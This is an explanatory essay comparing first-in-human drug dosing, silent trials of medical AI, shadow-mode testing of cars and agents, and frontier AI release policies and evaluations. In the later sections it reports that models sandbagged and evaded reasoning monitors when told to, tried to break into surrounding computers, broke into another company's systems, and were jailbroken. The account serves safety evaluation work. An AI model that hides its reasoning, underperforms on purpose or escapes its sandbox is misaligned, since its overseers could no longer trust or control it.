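The monkeys were a poor guide because the T cells that mainly cause the reaction in people lack CD28 in that species. A safety margin can allow for people being several times more sensitive than an animal, but it is of little use if the animal cannot have the reaction at any dose.

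A different calculation would have given a warning. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is approximately

share occupied = C ÷ (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors. For a 70-kilogram man with 2.5 liters of blood plasma, 0.1 mg/kg of TGN1412 gives a concentration of about 19 nanomoles per liter. K was about 1.9, so the first dose would have occupied roughly 91% of the receptors. Occupying only 10% would have taken about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of the actual dose.

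This is the reasoning behind the *minimal anticipated biological effect level*, or MABEL, the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people. The EU issued a guideline for high-risk drugs in 2007. EUPATI, a European program that teaches patients about drug development, explains in *Setting the first in human dose* that developers now use the MABEL and a safety factor to set the first dose of many biotechnology drugs.

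Under the current European guideline, the developer bases the first dose on the MABEL (the lowest dose expected to have a biological effect), the active dose or the dose that caused no harm in animals, depending on how uncertain the evidence is. In healthy volunteers, the first dose should normally be below the active dose. This flexibility seems sensible, because starting a familiar kind of drug at a thousandth of a useful dose would add many groups of volunteers to the trial, and the developer would learn little from them.

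There is some evidence that a lower starting dose would have worked for TGN1412. In a later Russian trial, volunteers received the same antibody at doses from 0.0001 to 0.007 mg/kg, and none had a cytokine storm.

Dosing the men ten minutes apart was a separate mistake. If the staff had treated one man and waited until the evening, the other five would not have been harmed. The European Medicines Agency now expects each group to begin with a single volunteer on the drug, plus one on placebo at the same time if the trial includes a placebo. The staff then watch for reactions before they treat anyone else. This does not protect the first volunteer, so it cannot replace a low dose.

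### Rennes, 2016

The second disaster involved BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial. It blocked an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The trial, at a clinic in Rennes, France, began with a cautious single dose of 0.25 mg, and single doses rose to 100 mg. Other groups then took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg a day for ten days. None of these volunteers had a serious reaction that the investigators attributed to the drug.

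In January 2016 six men began taking 50 mg of the drug a day. On the fifth day, one of them fell ill and went to the hospital. The clinic gave the other five their sixth dose the next morning, before it stopped the trial. The first man died a week after he was admitted. Four of the others developed neurological symptoms, and some had lasting damage.

The daily dose was half of what others had safely taken as a single dose, but the total dose was higher than in any earlier group. By the fifth day each man had taken 250 mg, whereas the volunteers on 20 mg a day had taken 200 mg over ten days. Experts convened by the French regulator thought the drug had probably acted on something other than its intended target, with an effect that built up over several days.

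They also concluded that a dose 10 to 40 times lower would probably have blocked the enzyme completely. The volunteers therefore faced extra risk from a higher dose that could hardly have made the drug more effective. The European guideline, revised in 2017, asks developers to take this into account when they set the maximum exposure. Its stopping rule would also have applied on the evening of the fifth day, provided that the doctors accepted the drug as a possible cause and told the clinic in time.

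Treating one man first might not have helped if the others had followed too soon. In London a wait of a few hours would have been enough, but in Rennes the first volunteer would have had to start at least five days before the others. The European Medicines Agency lets the length of the wait depend on the drug, so the developer has to guess how slowly an unknown harm might appear.

### Fewer animal tests

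Both drugs had been tested in more than one animal species. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to reduce such testing, and argued that most failures in drug development happen because the drug doesn't work or because it has safety problems that animal tests didn't reveal. This suggests that better methods would be valuable. It doesn't show that animal tests are useless, because it leaves out the dangerous compounds that the tests stopped before anyone took them.

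The first changes, in an FDA draft guidance from December 2025, applied only to antibodies that bind a single target. *FDA issues draft guidance to reduce primate testing for certain antibodies*, from Fierce Biotech, reports that developers could replace six-month primate studies with three-month studies in primates, dogs or mini-pigs, combined with what is known about similar antibodies, and in some cases could skip even the shorter study. In March 2026 the FDA issued another draft, on how to validate the alternatives.

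A broader rule change on 21 September 2026 replaced "animal tests" in the regulations with "nonclinical tests", a term that also covers tests using human cells, miniature organs on chips and computer models. According to the FDA (2026), the rule neither bans animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence. Developers still have to show that the first dose is acceptably safe, but they have more ways to do so.

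The shift away from animal testing may be slow. *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that a group of experts saw some impact after a year but expected that it would be hard to expand the program and get other countries to follow. A company that wants to run trials in several countries may have to keep doing the animal studies until all those countries accept the alternative.

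The TGN1412 case supports both testing drugs on human cells and validating those tests carefully. After the London trial, British researchers found that human white blood cells released large amounts of signaling proteins when the antibody was fixed to a surface, but hardly any when it floated freely in the liquid. A company could therefore have tested the drug on the right cells and seen nothing alarming if it had left the antibody floating freely.

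### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several authors want AI to go through similar stages, as Park and colleagues propose for medical AI. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends approval gates modeled on the FDA's for large general-purpose models. But in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that simple drug-style approval would fit the most advanced models poorly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and the harms may spread beyond the user.

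A drug is easier to define because its molecule, unlike software, stays the same after approval. Park and colleagues accept that a system which keeps learning may need to repeat several phases at once. They also point out that the effect of medical AI depends on whether its users understand and trust it, so the results of a trial in one hospital may be a poor guide to results in another where doctors ignore the software's advice or follow it blindly.

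Another difference is that most drugs act only in the body of the person who agreed to take them, whereas an AI agent may be able to edit the records of customers who were never asked for consent.

Dose is the hardest part of the comparison to carry over from drugs. For a car, speed is a fair equivalent. A car at 10 mph has a ninth of the energy it has at 30 mph and can stop in a much shorter distance, so a developer can start slowly and speed up as the evidence improves. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are the number of users and the permissions it has. Adding users exposes more people to a fault but doesn't make the harm to each of them worse. Permissions do affect how bad the harm can be, but they increase in jumps, because an agent either can delete a database or can't.

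Raising a dose gradually is safe only if warning signs appear before serious harm. A volunteer may feel dizzy at 20 mg, and the staff can then stop before anyone takes 50 mg. But when an agent has read files without a mistake for a month, the staff still have little warning of what it will do once it can delete them. A toxicologist would widen the safety margin for a drug that gave so little warning. The equivalent for an agent would be to grant the new permission first on a copy of the files, or with a backup that the staff have already practiced restoring.

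The practice of treating one volunteer first is easier to apply to AI systems. A company can release a new version to one car or one agent, with a stopping rule written in advance. Copies of the same software share the same faults, so releasing a thousand at once repeats the mistake made in London on a larger scale. The company still has to decide how long to wait before releasing more copies, because a test that lasts an afternoon will miss a fault that builds up over several days, as the harm did in Rennes.

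## How much can be tested in a live setting without letting the AI act?

Before letting a new system act, a company can run it in shadow mode, recording its answers without acting on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. The patients and data are real, but a wrong answer does no harm as long as nobody who might act on it sees it.

### How a silent trial works

Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that runs silent trials for AI that reads pathology slides. The hospital first freezes the AI model, so that every result concerns the same version. The trial then goes as follows:

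1. The software regularly searches the hospital's records for new cases that fit the trial.
2. It retrieves each slide and sends it to the model.
3. It stores the answer, along with the time, the model version and any error.
4. Doctors diagnose and treat the patient as usual, without seeing the answer.
5. When the true result arrives, perhaps weeks later, researchers compare it with the stored answer.

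The first two steps are easy to overlook, because in a test on stored data somebody has already chosen the cases and collected the files. In a working hospital, a blood result the model needs may arrive only after the doctor has decided. A silent trial can show how often this happens and whether the model's answers come soon enough to be useful.

A silent trial has to use the real equipment, though. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an eye-disease system that matched specialists on stored images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections made it reject images or time out. A silent trial would have caught these problems only if nurses had taken the photographs in those clinics and sent them over those connections.

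### Accuracy on stored and live data

In 2020 a children's hospital in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) reports the model's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC was 0.90 on stored images but only 0.50, no better than chance, on live ones, where the model was classifying every kidney as obstructed.

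Most of the problem came from the image format. The stored images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting the new ones raised the AUC to about 0.85. The new patients were also younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected hardly helped. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was above 0.90. If doctors had been relying on the first version, they might have operated on healthy infants.

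A more recent fall in accuracy had no such simple cause. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a language-model system that searches cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its reports that are correct (precision) with the share of real events it finds (recall):

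F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On 263 stored notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. It then ran silently on 884 new notes over three months in 2025 and scored 0.72 for current side effects. The comparison is a little rough because the live score also covers judgments about the cause of a side effect and how certain the doctor was, but the system had scored at least 0.92 on those judgments too on stored notes. Its severity grades matched human review in only 62% of the live notes.

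Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to notes written years later, on different templates, about a wider range of cases. They conclude that such a system needs continuous monitoring and periodic recalibration. They then tested it as an aid to staff who checked its answers, which seems a sensible use for a system with that score.

Accuracy doesn't always fall in live testing. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-month silent trial of a model that predicts from a slide whether a lung tumor has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. The AUC was 0.890 on 197 samples, almost the same as the 0.896 on earlier cases.

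Before this trial, the model had learned from 5,174 slides from the same hospital, and the team had fixed the score thresholds. They also limited the trial to samples from the original tumor, because the model did worse on samples from places where the cancer had spread.

The model returned answers in a median of 44 minutes, compared with about 49 hours for the hospital's rapid genetic test. Depending on the thresholds, it could have replaced between 18% and 43% of those tests without loss of accuracy. The team plans to use the results to seek regulatory approval, but still wants a trial in which doctors act on the answers.

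### Alarm rates and rare events

A system that warns of emergencies can be accurate and still raise too many alarms. From January to April 2026, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia silently ran a model that estimated every 30 minutes whether each child in intensive care was about to deteriorate. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave at least an hour's warning of 73% of 99 emergencies. The hospital's existing automated tool caught 39%, and staff caught 23% in their twice-daily meetings to identify high-risk children.

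The model had caught 80% of emergencies on stored data. The fall to 73% may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval, 64% to 81%, includes the earlier figure. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the length of a silent trial should depend on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If these emergencies had been ten times rarer, the hospital would have needed about two and a half years to learn as much.

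The model raised about 0.21 alarms per patient per day, or roughly 20 a day in a unit with 100 beds. Only 4% of the alarms came before an emergency, so staff would respond to around 25 alarms for each useful one. A silent trial can measure that ratio before staff have to respond to the alarms.

Hospitals can also use the trial to choose the alarm rate. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran an X-ray system in shadow mode across seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The system can report 124 kinds of abnormality, and the trusts had to decide which should move a patient up the queue. The researchers compared 13,802 ordinary X-rays with 1,282 from patients known to have lung cancer.

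| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | Ordinary X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The researchers chose 32. Going up to 41 would have caught 18 more of the known cancers, but it would have given priority to more than a third of all patients, which defeats much of the purpose of prioritising. The figures for ordinary X-rays are a reliable measure of workload, but the researchers did not follow those patients up and assumed that 1% had a detectable cancer. They also left out cancers for which the original radiologist had reported nothing abnormal, so the study provides little evidence about whether the system finds cancers that radiologists miss.

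Differences between groups of patients are harder to measure because the groups can be tiny. In the second Toronto trial, the model caught all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but six cases are too few to estimate the true failure rate with much precision.

### What stays unknown while the answers are hidden

A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to the system. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can't directly establish whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload. The Philadelphia trial also did not show whether nurses would still hurry to a bedside after 24 false alarms.

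Gallifant and colleagues separately studied how people responded to the system. Seventeen research staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four, and the share of notes with every current severity grade correct rose from 19% to 26%. The staff also agreed with one another much more. They may have been reading more carefully, or they may all have been accepting the same suggestions, including wrong ones, and the study could not tell which.

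Live use can also reveal technical faults. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language-model adviser in Kenyan clinics. Slow computer systems at many clinicians' desks delayed its advice, a problem that testing before deployment had missed and the developers found by watching clinicians at work. After the launch, the adviser also ran silently, in shadow mode, for clinicians in the comparison group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

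Acting on the model's alarms also changes the data. Suppose 100 alarms would have preceded 12 emergencies if nobody had responded, and the staff now prevent six of them. The records show only six emergencies, so the model looks half as precise as it did in the silent trial, even though its alarms helped staff prevent the other six. If engineers retrain the model on those records without accounting for the treatment, it may learn to rate children like those six as low risk.

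Withholding alarms from staff may also harm patients. Some of the Philadelphia alarms came many hours before a child's heart stopped or breathing failed, and the staff never saw them. Withholding them seems defensible while nobody knows whether the alarms help, but researchers should decide before the trial what result would require them to end it early.

### Silent trials among the phases of medical AI

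Park and colleagues set out five phases, numbered to match those for drugs.

| Phase | Main work for medical AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Study users' needs, check the data, and build and test the algorithm |
| 1 | Set thresholds, evaluate the model on real-world data, and test usability in simulated cases |
| 2 | Have the intended users try the system in a controlled medical setting |
| 3 | Run a large trial of patients' outcomes with and without the system |
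| 4 | Monitor the system after deployment |

Park and colleagues don't mention silent trials, but these would fit naturally in phase 1, when models built on previously collected data should be tested on real-world data. In phase 3, they want researchers to compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, rather than comparing clinicians with the model.

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline by Vasey and colleagues, applies to the step after a silent trial, when clinicians first use the system's answers on a small scale. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts helped develop it, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. For example, researchers must say who will use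 the system and where it fits into patients' care. DECIDE-AI governs only reporting, so a study could follow every item even if the system it describes should not be used.

*Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI* suggests that researchers at this stage should first ask whether clinicians use the system, then whether it changes their decisions, and only then whether patients benefit. If the system changes no decisions, a large trial measuring patients' health would waste money.

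Silent trials have no formal guidelines of their own, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A review led by the university's researchers found that some trials used measures with no clinical value. The researchers are developing guidance and want silent trials to become mandatory.

### Whether a learning system can have a fixed gate

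A silent trial of a frozen model is good evidence only while the model stays frozen. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) argues that freezing suits language models badly. The models can learn from users' corrections, vendors replace them with newer versions, and people change how they use a model even when it stays the same. Hospitals may also soon run many models that affect one another, which would make testing each one alone impractical.

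Under a proposal called "dynamic deployment", a hospital keeps updating the system while monitoring patients' outcomes, doctors' time and experts' reviews of the answers. The trial then covers the whole arrangement, including the users and the method of updating. The proposal cites as a precedent early drug trials that use each patient's result to decide how to treat the next.

*Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* warns that an update may put patients at risk before anyone has validated it. Frequent updates also leave little evidence about each version, as they do for cars. With weekly updates, the Philadelphia hospital would have seen about eight emergencies per version, too few to distinguish a model that catches 73% of them from one that catches half.

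Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and for systems that work without human oversight. Their argument is much stronger for software that drafts notes, because a doctor can correct a bad draft.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because a hospital can keep the test the same while the model changes. It could run each update in shadow mode beside the current version, on the same patients, and switch only if the update met limits set in advance. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* adds that a hospital should have procedures for returning to an earlier version, and should suspend the system if its performance leaves those limits. This would work for monthly updates but not for a system that changes after every conversation, because there is no finished version to hold back for testing. The developer of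 such a system could restrict what it may learn, for example by letting it adapt the layout of its notes but not its advice on doses.

### Why a car's recorded data expire

In a car, the software runs in shadow mode while a person drives. This is a good test of whether the software recognizes pedestrians, since they look much the same whoever is driving, but a weaker test of how well the software drives.

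Suppose a car is traveling at 30 mph, or 44 feet per second. The driver brakes gently, slowing by 6 feet per second every second, when the software would have kept a constant speed. After t seconds, the car has traveled 44t − 3t² feet, but it would have traveled 44t feet under the software's control.

| Seconds | Real car | Imaginary car | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 feet | 44 feet | 3 feet |
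| 2 | 76 feet | 88 feet | 12 feet |
| 3 | 105 feet | 132 feet | 27 feet |

After three seconds, the cameras are recording the street from 27 feet behind where the software would have put the car. Engineers can partly correct for this by redrawing the scene from the new position, but they can't recover what other people would have done. Suppose that at that moment another driver pulls out of a side street 190 feet from the start because she sees the real car slowing. In a replay, the imaginary car is 58 feet from her at 30 mph, with barely enough room to stop. It looks as if the software nearly caused a crash, but she would probably have waited if she had seen a car coming at that speed.

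Recorded data can also make software look better than it is. At 30 mph, software that always aims one degree to the left of the correct course would drift about three feet in four seconds, enough to leave many lanes. In shadow mode the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the software always starts from a safe position, and the log shows only a steady disagreement of one degree. In 2018 Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found that two driving models with the same error on recorded data could drive very differently in simulation.

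Statisticians can sometimes use off-policy evaluation to estimate the results of choices that people rarely made. *AI as an intervention* recommends it alongside silent trials. If doctors gave a drug to one in ten similar patients and the AI would give it to all of them, researchers can count each treated patient ten times to estimate the AI's results. This works only if the doctors sometimes did what the AI would do and the researchers know why they did it.

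The method works much less well for long sequences of decisions. If the software agrees with the driver on 90% of decisions, and a trip involves 100 independent decisions, they will agree on every decision in only about one trip in 38,000. To test the other trips, engineers need a test track or a simulator in which other road users react.

### Agents that only propose actions

A language model that only writes text is straightforward to test in shadow mode. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests running the model beside the existing workflow and recording its answers for review. An agent is harder to test this way because each of its actions depends on the result of the previous one.

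A developer can replay a recorded task by giving the agent the original request and the recorded output of each tool. OpenAI has done this with incidents from its internal use. The replay works until the agent runs a command that wasn't run in the original task, because the record has no output for it.

A developer can also let the agent propose actions on a live system without carrying them out. Suppose an agent clearing out old invoices proposes to delete 400 files. If the test software reports success but deletes nothing, the agent may check the folder, find the files still there and try a more forceful command. The developer then learns how the agent responds to a failed deletion, which is useful but not what the test was for. It would be better to carry out the deletion on a copy of the folder, so that the agent sees the consequences.

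Allowing an agent to read live data but not change it is only a partial solution, because even a request to read an outside website can leak private information. An agent with that kind of access is already in a live test, even if its developer doesn't call it one.

There is some evidence that shadow mode finds faults in agents that a sandbox misses. In experiments on updates to agents that control physical machines, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that shadow mode revealed an average of 17 extra cases per run in which an update drifted from the agent's policy. It also revealed eight cases of unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing. However, the sandbox caught every case in which an update made the agent worse at recovering from errors, which was a good reason to run the sandbox first.

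*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that silent mode for laboratory agents be followed by a pilot in which the agent has limited privileges, a person explicitly approves its actions, and staff have a tested fallback. The approver's job is much like a safety driver's, so before relying on approvers, the developer should measure how often they catch bad proposals.

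## What do AI companies verify before outsiders use a new language model?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. The company at first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It later released larger versions in three steps.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the released model |
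|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and models with more of them are usually more capable.

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger versions with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text that the models had written. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version with 774 million parameters. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the largest version's text. It released that version in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

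Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and complained that outsiders could not check claims about a model they did not have. Others doubted that the delay protected anyone. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduates from Brown University, published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI defended the delay by saying it gave people time to study the risks, and the Cornell survey shows that some people used the time to do so.

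OpenAI had not said beforehand what finding would stop the next release. The absence of misuse of the small versions was also weak evidence about the larger ones, since spammers may have ignored the small versions only because their text was poorly written.

### A gate that works in reverse

Since 2023, several companies have published policies that state such findings in advance. Most use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company requires particular safeguards.

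Before outsiders use a new language model, the developer has to show that the model can't do certain dangerous things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, or that safeguards will prevent it from doing them for users. Before a car's first road test, by contrast, the developer has to show that the car can do certain things, such as stop on command.

Careless testing can lead a company to release a dangerous language model. If testers give the model poor instructions, it may fail to design a weapon that it could have designed with better ones, and the company may then release it. Poor setup has the opposite effect with a car, which fails its test and stays on the track. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having badly underestimated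 a model was low. The admission appears in its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating what a model can do. Testers use the model's most powerful settings, the best supporting software they have, and a version that almost never refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to use the model. If a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, OpenAI would use a testing method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

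OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The company chose these risks because it considers them plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Requiring that a risk be measurable is practical, since nobody can enforce a threshold without a test for it. But it means that hard-to-measure dangers get weaker rules. OpenAI, for example, puts a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown in a separate group for further research.

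The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a threshold for persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in 2025 because persuasion did not meet the new definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing and cited an evaluation by o3, an OpenAI model, that recommended putting persuasion at least in the research group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, gives another reason, that monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing a model beforehand. That seems right for an election campaign run from thousands of accounts, which no test of a single conversation would reveal. It is less convincing for a model that can talk one vulnerable person into something dangerous, because testers could look for that before release.

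### High and Critical

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, while one at the "Critical" level would create an unprecedented kind of risk. The table gives the definitions for cyberattacks.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
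| Safeguards against severe harm | Before release | During development, even if the company never plans to release the model |

A High model also needs protection against theft during development, and one rated High for cyber abilities needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. The stricter rule for Critical models makes sense because one could do great harm from the developer's own computers, either by itself or in the hands of a dishonest employee, so the dangerous part of the live test may begin months before any customer sees the model.

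Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and put the results into a capabilities report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders. The group can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a safeguards report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

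### One model's path to release

OpenAI has treated some models as High in cyberattack capability since February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, was Critical. It immediately imposed stricter security requirements without waiting for proof, and paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet them.

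OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. On a benchmark where models must turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected web browser, where it built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

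OpenAI next tested the safeguards, starting with those against deliberate misuse. It used a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for Sol.

That figure means less than a similar one would for a car, because attackers keep trying prompts until one works, whereas pedestrians don't look for the angle at which a car's cameras miss them. If every jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore adds filters that are separate from the model. It also watches accounts for suspicious patterns over several conversations, which should make someone who tries 20 jailbreaks in an evening easier to notice than someone who tries one.

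OpenAI also tested whether the model would cause harm without being asked. In one experiment, it gave Astra hacking tasks that were extremely hard or impossible, but Astra could try to break into the surrounding computers instead. Sol, without the safeguards customers get, attempted this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, even zero attempts in 300 independent tests would be compatible with a rate of up to 1%, and a model might behave better because it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests like this one with monitoring of real use and auditors who try to provoke bad behavior.

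OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a more realistic test, a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra still triggered warnings of serious misbehavior, but about half as many as Sol.

Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra was better at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating details. When researchers told it to underperform on tests, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI noted that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. These results don't cast doubt on the finding that Astra was Critical, because Astra had already shown the ability. But if a later model of this kind fails a test for a dangerous ability, that will be weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

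OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. It is debatable whether OpenAI followed the 2025 framework, which required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had stopped only part of the work, but it might argue that the rules it introduced in August were those safeguards.

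In the framework, OpenAI also promised to update it before any model became Critical. When OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026, it was still planning a revision that would cover training as well as release. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for evidence to be prepared before a training run continues, with a full framework still to come.

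OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model stays on isolated computers. Employees may then use it with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, which OpenAI considers a large change in risk. OpenAI therefore tests the model's behavior, and how easily staff can monitor it, before internal use as well as before public release.

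### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic previously had a stricter written rule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed it to deploy a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI that could sabotage the organizations relying on it, and for AI that could automate research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. For the lower weapons threshold, for example, it plans to keep its filters at least as strong as they are now, and it recommends that the industry provide a "strong argument" that individuals and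 small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic began relying more on arguments partly because its old tests were becoming less informative. In February 2026, it acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It now reports on the risks of all its models every three to six months and adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

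Anthropic's filters are easier to test. The company pays outsiders who find ways around them, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as all of them combined. Anthropic compared an automated system with the rewards program for its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met. The company can run an automated attacker against every new version, but a person may still think of a trick that the software would not try.

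The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse and for AI research. Testers also use alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous, so that the company has time to prepare. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation.

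### Two releases in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages less than three months later.

| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before outsiders had access | A 24-hour review of the model's behavior before wide internal use, then tests of its abilities and behavior | Tests for Critical hacking ability, and automated attacks on its safeguards |
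| Limited access | From April, large technology companies and more than 40 other organizations, for defensive security work | From 26 June, partners whose names OpenAI had given to the US government |
| Wider access | New filters tried first on a less capable model | Public release in July, after further testing by people |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgment. It wanted the people who maintain important software to fix it before attackers had a similar model. Staged release can achieve this even if the company learns nothing from it, as long as the maintainers use the time.

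Limited access is a poor test of safeguards against misuse, though, because a bank's security team has no reason to try to get a weapon design out of the model. A month without a successful jailbreak among such users would be weak evidence that the safeguards will work when anyone can sign up. Anthropic therefore planned to try its new filters on a less capable public model, Claude Opus, before it released models like Mythos widely. This seems a good way to test the filters against real attackers, because a weaker model can do less damage if a filter fails.

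The US government had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that Sol, the strongest version, found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI judged that it was not Critical. The company had also spent 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to attack its own safeguards. The number of serious weaknesses found, and how many were still open at release, would be more informative than this measure of effort.

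Between the preview and the public release, OpenAI planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers, and it expected to widen the list of approved customers after a week. After an incident in July, in which models under evaluation broke into another company's systems, OpenAI designed a test in which Sol tried to break into surrounding computers 56% of the time. No such test existed when Sol came out, though this tendency now counts heavily in release decisions. OpenAI believes that the safeguards around its public models would have prevented the incident.

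### What companies leave to the field

Companies keep adjusting many of a model's properties after release, including its tone, how often it refuses harmless requests and how sensitive its filters are. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted, and planned to adjust them based on real use.

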